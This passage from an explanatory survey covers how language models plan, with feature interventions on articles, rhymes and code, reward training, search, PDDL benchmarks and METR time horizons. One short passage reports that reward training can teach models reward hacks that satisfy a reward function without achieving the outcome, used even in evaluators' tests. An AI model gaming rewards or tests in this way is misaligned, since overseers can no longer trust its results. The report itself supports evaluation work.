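The paper's example of meeting the first condition but not the second is "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which meets the first condition. The second condition requires the later word to affect the words before it, and the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called. In "an accountant", the later word determines the earlier one, because "accountant" takes "an" rather than "a". Without the second condition,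 any early guess about a later word would count as a plan.

### Finding features and changing them

Single activations are hard to interpret because each number responds to many unrelated things. Hanna and Ameisen therefore use transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate one part of each layer, the feed-forward block that processes each position separately. A transcoder takes the block's input $h$, turns it into a much longer list $z$ in which most numbers are zero, and predicts the block's output from that list:

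$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Here $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the weights $W$ and $b$. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature, and each layer has 163,840 of them. Ideally a feature responds to a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

Researchers test a feature by changing $z$ to an edited list $z'$, adding $W_{dec}(z' - z)$ to the block's real output and letting the rest of the model run as usual. Setting the feature's entry to zero switches the feature off, and multiplying the entry by five amplifies it.

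Hanna and Ameisen applied this to five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. After the 14-billion-parameter (14B) model reads "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" are active, and they activate other features that promote "an". The researchers searched for these planning features automatically by checking which features active at "is" either promoted the expected noun or responded mainly to texts that contained it.

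### The article experiments

The test set had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 required "an". All the models did well on "a", the more common article. The share of the 105 "an" cases in which a model wrote "an" (its recall) depended strongly on the model's size.

| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Planning features on "an" examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | None: always "a" | Seldom active |
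| 4B and 8B | In between, rising with size | Far fewer active when the model is wrong than when it is right |
| 14B | Above 80% | Many active, whether right or wrong |

Hanna and Ameisen set a model's planning features to zero where it had answered correctly and multiplied them by five where it had failed. On "an" examples, zeroing lowered the probability of the correct article and amplifying raised it sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models. On "a" examples, neither change had much effect, presumably because the models write "a" by default. Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't help.

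To test whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, through some accidental similarity, the researchers amplified them while freezing all the other features. The effect was much weaker than without freezing, and amplification hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through later features.

Sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1" are stronger evidence of planning than "an accountant", which the model may simply treat as one long word. In these sentences, the answer to a subtraction determines the verb. The 8B and 14B models always chose "is" when it was correct, and changing the planning features again affected the choice. The smallest models wrote "are" and then gave the correct number, as in "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb.

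These models had been further trained to follow instructions. Versions without this training were slightly better at "an" from 1.7B upward, which suggests that learning to predict text is enough to produce this kind of planning, but they did much worse on the subtraction sentences. The results also varied by language. In Spanish, where the noun determines "el" or "la", the models had few planning features and the interventions had little effect. In Chinese, a noun determines the measure word before it, somewhat as "bread" calls for "loaf". Across ten examples, replacing one noun's features with another's produced the expected new measure word about half the time at best.

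### Rhyming couplets

Rhyme is a harder test of planning than article choice, because the end of a line of verse can constrain much earlier words, whereas an article depends on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines that Qwen-3-32B had written on 43 topics, and asked each model for a second line. The 14B model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time.

The model seems to have rhymed mostly by retrieving the rhyme sound late in the line. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Its features showed little planning at the start of the second line. Partway through, features for "near the end of a line" became active and directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the sound "-ayed" were active. The model copied that information forward, which led to "laid".

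The researchers then tried to replace the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and the features for a different sound by 7. The larger models ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the rhyme features cause the later word, as forward planning requires.

Backward planning would require the middle of the new line to suit the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the altered lines and had the models complete them under the same intervention. The models did no better than with the original lines, so the intervention changed the middle words, but not in a way that clearly prepared for the new ending. The 8B and 14B models showed slight signs of improvement, and some of their features produced short set-ups such as "in the night" or "a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, amplifying such features gave a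 coherent, properly adapted phrase containing the intended word only 10% of the time.

Anthropic had reported a much stronger result in 2025 for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" and changed the words before the rhyme to fit. When they injected a chosen end word in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that this result meets both conditions over most of a line.

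Other models can complete the same couplet without planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Its features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared 14 open models from three families. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line now rhymed with "fear". These are the percentages when they copied every layer:

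| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Copying every layer at the last word is much like changing the word itself, so the first column mainly confirms that the models rhyme with what they read. At the line break, only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information. Probes could also decode the rhyme there in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but it had almost no effect in those two. *What's the plan?* (2026) instead added an average activation pattern at a chosen position. According to Ma and Rui, it found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters also rely on the last word.

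In Gemma-3-27B, rhyme information moves from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads, the components that carry information between positions. These heads accounted for about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the most effective single layer. The experiment used only five pairs of lines. Because it counted end rhymes, it supports forward planning but doesn't test whether the model wrote the middle of the second line to suit the ending.

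### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani and colleagues also looked for plans in short Python programs written by Gemma-2-2B. They suppress features that promote a token the model writes later, then let the model write again. They call it planning if the next token changes, something between it and the later token changes, and the later token disappears. They call it improvisation if the features matter only immediately before the later token.

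One problem asked for a list of pairs sorted by the second element. The usual solution names the list, then adds a comma and `key=lambda x: x[1]`, where the 1 picks out the second element. While the model was predicting the comma, features for that "1" were active, eight tokens early. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

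Of 60 problems that the model could solve, the method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In some of the unclear cases, suppression produced nonsense, or the later token already appeared in the prompt. The definition is also looser than Hanna and Ameisen's, because suppressing a feature can change the words in between even if the model didn't choose them to suit the later token. In the sorting example, the comma clearly suits the later token, because it is only needed if another argument follows.

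The version of Gemma without instruction training solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It had planning features too, but they sometimes promoted the wrong token. For a formula that needed a "2", it also had features promoting a minus sign, which led to a wrong answer. Suppressing the minus sign gave the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training improves existing plans rather than creating the ability to plan, though 24 problems are too few to be sure of this.

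### Plans or by-products?

A feature can predict later words even if the model computed it only to help choose the next one. For example, recognising that a text is a recipe helps the model choose the next word, but it also indicates that "oven" is more likely to appear twenty words later. In a 2024 study cited by Pochinkov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues call such features "breadcrumbs". The alternative is "pre-caching", in which the model computes something now because it will be useful later.

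Breadcrumbs could explain many probing results. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), two models generated random samples separated by commas. Their activations predicted upcoming samples, but much less accurately for samples further ahead. The predictions became far more accurate as the context grew, and for Qwen they were almost perfect. The paper interprets this as the model increasingly following its plan, but a probe's predictions would also improve if the output became more regular.

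Ma and Rui's probes predicted text about eight tokens ahead far better from the line break of a couplet than in ordinary text, where they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. So the models process couplets differently, but Ma and Rui point out that the difference could just be heavy attention to the rhyming word. Their interventions make that the likelier explanation for Qwen and Llama.

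The experiments on "a" and "an" don't fit clearly into either category. The "accountant" feature helps predict the current token, as a breadcrumb would, but only because the choice of article depends on the next word. Models may learn this feature because next-token training directly rewards predicting "an", whereas many different words could fill the middle of a line of verse and still leave room for a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen similarly suggest that models learn to plan case by case, where planning lowers the loss enough and simpler methods no longer help. They add that teacher forcing may reduce the pressure to plan, since a model that fails to predict "an" in training never has to continue from its own mistake.

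### Game-playing networks trained by reward

A network that learns from reward has to continue from its own mistakes. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player can push boxes but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In 2025, Bush and colleagues studied a network trained on Sokoban. According to Nainani and colleagues' description of the result, the network's activations encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle. Jenner and colleagues found that the chess program Leela represents the best moves up to three turns ahead.

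Such plans are easier to recognise than plans for a sentence, because the researcher knows the rules and can list the possible moves. Hanna and Ameisen expect that reinforcement learning on a language model's own outputs would also put more pressure on it to plan, but they didn't test this.

### How far ahead models plan

The distance depends heavily on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and on path-finding. They summarised the activations over the prompt, and the model's state before each later token, as codes from a limited set. Then they computed the mutual information between the two codes:

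$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information between two codes is zero if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. On the grammar, it had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the first. On paths with two unknown nodes between start and goal, the prompt activations carried more information about the second unknown node than about the first, which is consistent with working backward from the goal. The model trained only on next tokens found 92% of these paths. Training on several tokens at once did not consistently change how far ahead the activations carried information.

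Each graph also had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When the ordinary model found one correct path, its earlier activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. The model may have kept both solutions available, but it could have produced the same result by only marking which nodes lie on some valid path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues made no interventions to distinguish these two explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is better evidence that a model can keep alternatives available.

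In these experiments, interventions have confirmed plans only up to about the length of a line of verse or a short piece of code. Evidence about whole paragraphs comes mainly from decoding, which also suggests that models plan only a short way ahead. When Pochinkov and colleagues generated text from Gemma-2-9B's activations just before a paragraph break, the text's similarity to the next paragraph averaged only 0.12, compared with 0.48 when they used activations at the break itself.

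Within a family, larger models usually plan better, but this pattern doesn't always hold across families. Llama-3.1-70B made almost no use of rhyme information at the line break, while the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did use it, and Gemma-2-2B planned parts of some programs. Few feature-level studies cover large open models because transcoders for them are scarce, so Hanna and Ameisen could trace features only in models with up to 14 billion parameters, where planning several tokens ahead was still rare.

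## Giving a trained predictor goals: conditioning, search and reward training

In the experiments on articles and rhymes, the plans served only to continue a text well. An agent has to reach an outcome someone chose, such as a booked flight or a program that passes its tests. Engineers can put that goal in the model's input, in a search program that runs the model, or in the reward for further training. Many coding agents use all three methods, which fail in different ways.

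### Putting the goal in the context

The simplest method is to write the goal before the text the model has to continue. A user's instruction works this way, and so did the label "C:" in the route records for the grid. If training texts that begin with a goal tend to continue with actions that reach it, the model's output will too. Any planning happens inside the network or in the reasoning it writes out, and no other program checks the result.

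In 2021, Chen, Lu and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning with the Decision Transformer. They trained a transformer on recorded runs of video games and simulated robots. Each record listed the total reward still to come, the state and the action at every step, and the model learned to predict the action. To use the model, an operator enters the desired total reward at the start, and the software subtracts each reward as it arrives. The model then predicts each action without using Q-values or search. On the grid, runs to C would begin "10, A, right" and runs to D would begin "2, A, down", so a model trained on them goes right when given "10, A".

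This method can confuse luck with skill. Suppose that C pays 10 only one time in ten and otherwise pays nothing, while D always pays 2, and that half of the recorded runs went to each. Every run that earned 10 went right. A model asked for 10 therefore always goes right and earns 1 on average, although going down would earn 2. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{P(a \mid s)\,P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

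Here $R$ is the requested total. The rule favours actions that often came before that total in the records, which may not be the actions that give the highest total on average. The rarer the requested total, the more likely that only risky actions ever led to it.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba analysed this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). To fix it, they group runs that differ only by chance and label each run with its group's average. This would label runs to C as 1 and runs to D as 2, so requesting 2 would send the robot down.

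Prompts that describe a good outcome can also favor risky choices that happened to succeed. After "The following trade tripled the investor's money", a good predictor should describe the kind of trade that can triple money, which is usually a large bet that most people lose. Asking for a correct proof is safer because luck has little to do with whether a proof is correct. Requests can also go beyond the data. If no recorded run earned 20, the records don't determine what the model should do when asked for 20.

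### Searching over proposed steps

A search program can keep the goal outside the model. The Countdown puzzle from the multi-token experiments, where the task is to make 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97, shows how a search over text works.

1. The language model proposes a few operations, such as 97 − 40, 14 − 11 and 40 + 11.
2. The program carries out each one and writes down the numbers that remain. After 97 − 40, these are 11, 14 and 57.
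3. An evaluator rates the chance of still reaching 19 from each set of numbers.
4. The program keeps the best few sets, discards the others and asks the model for the next operation. From 11, 14 and 57, the operation 14 − 11 leaves 3 and 57, and 57 / 3 is 19.

Yao and colleagues popularised this method in 2023 as Tree of Thoughts, with GPT-4 as both proposer and evaluator. On a similar puzzle, GPT-4 solved 4% of problems with ordinary written reasoning and 74% with the search. These scores are now out of date, since newer models can try alternatives and reject them in their own written reasoning.

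In this method, the evaluator and the final test specify the goal, and the search program plans using the model's suggestions. If the target changes from 19 to 20, the program can search for 20 without retraining. The robot with stored numbers couldn't adapt this way when the rewards on C and D changed places.

The weak point of search is the evaluator. If 1% of a model's proposed solutions are right, and a checker accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted solutions will be wrong. A longer search produces more accepted solutions, but the share of wrong ones stays the same. If the evaluator gives scores and the program keeps the highest-scoring solution, more search can make the result worse by finding solutions that the evaluator greatly overrates.

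Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models can't plan by themselves and can't reliably check their own plans. In 2024 he and his colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a system in which a language model writes a complete plan and conventional software checks it against a formal description of the available actions. The software returns a list of errors, and the model revises the plan. This repeats until a plan passes the check or the attempts run out.

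Any plan that passes the checker is valid according to the formal description, but the loop may never produce one. With up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 reached 82% on a set of block-stacking problems but only about 10% when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. Someone also has to write the description, and the checker will approve plans that rely on a mistake in it. Many everyday goals, such as writing a persuasive letter, have no checker.

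The model can also be used just once, before the search begins. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), language models write programs that each apply to a whole class of planning problems. Some programs choose actions directly, while others estimate how promising a state is, and a planner uses those estimates to guide its search. The direct programs were faster on simple problems, but search with the estimates solved more complex ones.

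### Training on a reward

Reward training changes the model itself. Let $p_0(y)$ be the original model's probability of producing the output $y$ for some prompt, $p(y)$ the new model's probability, and $R(y)$ the reward. The usual objective is to maximise

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models agree and grows as the new one moves away from the old. The number β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the original model writes fluent, sensible text, and a model trained only to maximize the reward may stop doing so.

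The best $p$ has an exact formula. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't help, so $R(y) - \beta\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$ must have the same value for every output. Solving for $p(y)$ gives

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The same equation, solved for $R$, turns a pair of models into a reward function, which is useful in inverse reinforcement learning.)

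Suppose a model chooses between two plans, one with probability 0.1 and reward 1, the other with probability 0.9 and reward 0. With β = 0.25, the formula multiplies the rewarded plan's weight by $e^4$, or about 54.6. The weights become 5.46 and 0.9, so the rewarded plan's probability rises to 5.46 / 6.36, or about 0.86. Raising it to 1 would increase the divergence penalty by more than it would increase the expected reward. The objective equals 0.10 if the probabilities stay the same, 0.42 if the model always chooses the rewarded plan, and 0.46 at the optimum.

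The result depends heavily on how likely the good plan was to begin with:

| β | New probability, if the old one was 0.1 | New probability, if the old one was one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.000003 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | Above 0.999 | 0.02 |

If rewards are only 0 or 1 and depend only on the output, then as β shrinks towards zero, the new model approaches the old model conditioned on success. Reward training and conditioning are therefore closely related. They differ when chance affects the reward, because reward training uses the average reward of each action. On the grid where C gives a reward of 10 one time in ten, a model that starts out evenly split goes down to D about 98% of the time after reward training with β = 0.25.

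No computer can list every possible text, so training approximates the formula by sampling. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. The software compares each answer's score with the group's average, then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If one answer in eight is right, the average is 0.125, so the right answer gets a strong push upward and each wrong one a weak push downward. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. This happens 43% of the time with a 10% success rate, and nearly always with a success rate of one in a million.

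The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correctness, passing tests, valid proofs and simulator scores among the automatic checks that can supply the reward. It gives these checks as one reason this training became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this approach with external search loops. The model generates its own reasoning steps, and reward training strengthens the patterns that lead to correct answers, although nobody programmed those patterns.

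In reward training, the goal is in the training software, as a reward function. Developers can delete this function after training without changing the model's behaviour. The model's weights encode whatever behaviours earned reward, which may include planning towards the intended outcome but may also include tricks that satisfied the reward function without achieving that outcome. Models can use such tricks, known as reward hacks, in evaluators' tests too. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, searches its test runs for them with both software and human reviewers.

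### Rewarding predictions during pretraining

Reward training usually comes after next-token training, but two methods from 2025 make it part of the prediction task itself. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong and colleagues have the model write some reasoning before it predicts the next token, and they reward it if the prediction matches the actual text, so any text can supply the right answers. The term "pre-training" is somewhat misleading, because their experiments started from a model that could already reason.

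RLP, a method from Nvidia researchers, gives a graded reward. For each thought that the model writes, the reward is

$$r = \log p(x \mid \text{context, thought}) - \log \bar{p}(x \mid \text{context})$$

where $x$ is the true next token and $\bar{p}$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If the true token has probability 0.2 without the thought and 0.5 with it, the reward is about 0.92. A thought that lowers the probability to 0.1 earns about −0.69.

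Both methods reward extra computation before a prediction, so they could teach a model to write notes that work backward from a goal, which would make the star graphs easy. The aim is still to predict the author's next words, so the methods don't give the model an outcome to bring about. As with teacher forcing, the model also gets no practice at recovering from a bad prediction.

### New skill or better selection

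The formula for reward training multiplies the model's old probabilities, which suggests that training only selects among outputs the model could already produce. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, pass@k is $1 - (1-q)^k$.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and reward training raises its success rate on one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the original model solves both problems about 99% of the time, while the trained model solves only one. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes results of this kind from a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, in which the original models caught up when they had enough attempts. The paper's subtitle describes what reward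 training adds as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", and the paper also cites work that found backtracking and self-checking in models before any reward training.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) disagrees. It cites studies on controlled tasks such as Countdown, where pass@k rose substantially after training, and argues that models build new chains of reasoning by getting better at sub-tasks they could already solve. A simple calculation makes this plausible. If a solution needs 50 steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the chain succeeds about once in 100 billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises each step's success rate to 95%, the chain succeeds about 8% of the time.

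In a strict sense, that solution was already present, because a language model gives almost every text some probability above zero. But nobody could have found it by sampling. The dispute is partly about how many attempts should count. For an agent that gets one attempt, a rise from nearly zero to 8% is a new ability for practical purposes. The formula doesn't resolve this dispute, because it treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same weights for every prompt and can apply what it learned on easy problems to hard ones.

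We can't tell from these scores whether planning in particular has improved. The success rate can rise because the model chooses better first steps or because it makes fewer mistakes later, and pass@k doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Formal planning tests

Planning researchers write problems in PDDL, a formal language for describing the objects, the starting state, the goal, and the conditions and effects of each action. In a delivery problem, for example, a truck can drive only between connected cities, and the goal may be to get a package to London. A plan is a list of actions, and software can check exactly whether it works.

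PlanBench, which Kambhampati's group introduced in 2022, made such problems a standard test for language models. Early models did badly. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary block-stacking problems, but only 52.8% when the names were disguised. Those problems are small: they have at most five blocks, and the best plans take at most 16 steps.

The best current evidence comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which the researchers have since extended to models from 2026. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including some with 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the formal description, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but couldn't use tools. The researchers checked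 every plan with external software but, unlike in an LLM-Modulo loop, didn't send errors back for another try. They compared the models with three conventional planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had 30 minutes per problem.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
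| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results refute the general claim that language models can't solve planning problems without outside help. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4.1 probably comes from its training for problems that need reasoning, though the two models also differ in other ways.

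Gemini's first place depends on the choice of domains. Its lead over the planner Scorpion Maidu comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where Gemini solved 89 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. Both domains have repetitive action patterns, which suit language models. On the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156. In Rovers, one of those six, Scorpion Maidu solved nearly twice as many as Gemini.

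Replacing names with random ones tests whether a model relies on familiar words. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Sokoban and three other domains from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training data. However, with random names it solved seven fewer problems in total across those four domains, and also seven fewer across the four it never recognised. Memory of familiar puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

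Gemini often solved the block-stacking problems with a fixed method, putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This always works and needs little search, but it can take far more moves than necessary. The test accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible. The planners also ran on a single processor core and often took only seconds, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips.

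### Task horizons

PDDL problems tell the model everything it needs to know in advance. Software work doesn't, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how agents cope with it. METR has experts in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity complete a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

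$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the human time and $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the agent succeeds half the time, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. If $b$ is 1, the horizon for 80% success is only a quarter as long. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

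According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025. METR published its latest measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. According to the same account, the length of such tasks doubles about every 3.6 months.

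The trend is more reliable than the individual values. METR's earlier task set had too few hard tasks for the strongest models, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that a plausible systematic error in these times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

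The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

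Critics focus on what the tasks leave out. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences from real work: software scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited and few tasks penalise mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low threshold and that some of the gains probably come from the tools around the model. The November update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations, none of which METR staff judged useful, and the models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

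OpenAI's internal figures are much lower than METR's. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. That would put the 50% horizon at around two or three hours rather than a week. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff use a mixture of models and the company estimates both the success rates and the human times. The type of work also matters a great deal. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between benchmark results and real work is growing, and blames it on benchmarks that select tidy tasks.

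### Long tasks and explicit goals

When an agent completes a week-long task, the whole system pursues a goal in the practical sense that it keeps its work directed at the result the instructions describe. Random activity, or good text unrelated to the task, wouldn't pass the tests.

Completing long tasks doesn't show that the network stores an explicit goal and plans far ahead. The instructions usually remain in the context, and surrounding software, called a scaffold, supplies tools and keeps the loop running. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent could do much of this by reading the latest error message and fixing the error. It would need persistence and good local judgement, but it may never look more than a few steps ahead. Few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes, so the agent can try things and undo them.

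A PDDL test is stricter about foresight because the model has to submit the entire plan before any of it is carried out, although it can still follow a recipe. We learn even less from it about the model's own goals, since the goal is written in the problem file. If someone changes that goal, a competent model will plan for the new one just as readily. A good score therefore shows that the model can plan for a goal it is given, but not what it would aim for without one.

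### What a capable agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that anyone who can query an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals can recover the transition probabilities of its environment from its choices. This implies that such an agent must contain the information needed to predict the results of its actions. LeCun doubts that today's agents can make these predictions.

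The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes the state fully, the transition probabilities don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. A simple goal is to reach certain states, either at the next step or eventually, and may also specify actions. A compound goal combines simple goals in sequence or as alternatives. Its depth $n$ is the greatest number of sub-goals in any one sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance.

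Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and $\hat{P}$ the recovered estimate. For $n$ greater than 1, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible ($\delta = 0$), the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound at depth 51 rises to about 0.14. For a rare transition with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

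The proof gives the agent choices. If the robot on square A sometimes slips when it tries to go right, an observer can estimate how often by setting a goal that the robot can satisfy in either of two ways: try the move 100 times and succeed at most 70 times, or try it 100 times and succeed more than 70 times. The robot must commit to one with its first action. If it chooses "more than 70", but chooses "at most 80" when the threshold is raised to 80, then the move probably works between 70% and 80% of the time. A robot without this information couldn't choose well at every threshold.

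Richens and colleagues also show that agents whose goals concern only the next state don't need a world model. No procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent, even a perfect one.

They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This matters for language models because their abilities are uneven. METR found that GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours.

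The result concerns information, and Richens and colleagues are clear that it doesn't show how an agent uses that information or whether it plans. A giant table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, since an observer could work out the transition probabilities from its entries, but looking up an action in the table isn't planning. A real network is far too small to store such a table, so a compact world model is a more likely explanation, but that argument is separate from the proof.

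Nobody has shown that a language-model agent meets the theorem's conditions outside small artificial environments. Real agents see only part of the world's state, and no one can test them on every compound goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the conditions by extending the result to agents with incomplete information and showing that competence at goals with only two alternatives is enough.

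The theorem also takes the agent's goal as known, because the observer sets it, so it can't be used to find the aims of an agent whose goals nobody chose. Richens and colleagues compare the theorem, which works out a world model from a policy and a goal, with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a world model.

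## How agents generate and choose their own goals

An agent that can plan for any goal still needs someone to supply one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, separates autonomous exploration from the usual arrangement, in which every action serves a given task. Researchers call an agent that sets its own goals, as in goal exploration, *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Such an agent has no demonstrator to copy, so it has to discover which outcomes are possible and how to reach them.

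### The goal-exploration loop

On the six-square grid, a robot without rewards could repeat these steps:

1. List the possible goals, such as "be on B" or "be on F".
2. Pick one, say F.
3. Act, using a policy that takes the goal as an input along with the current square.
4. Test whether the robot reached F.
5. Store the moves and the result.
6. Use the result to improve the policy and to update the choice of the next goal.

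The software stores the current goal explicitly, so an observer can read it. The loop doesn't require planning, since a robot could go through all six steps with a policy that never looks ahead.

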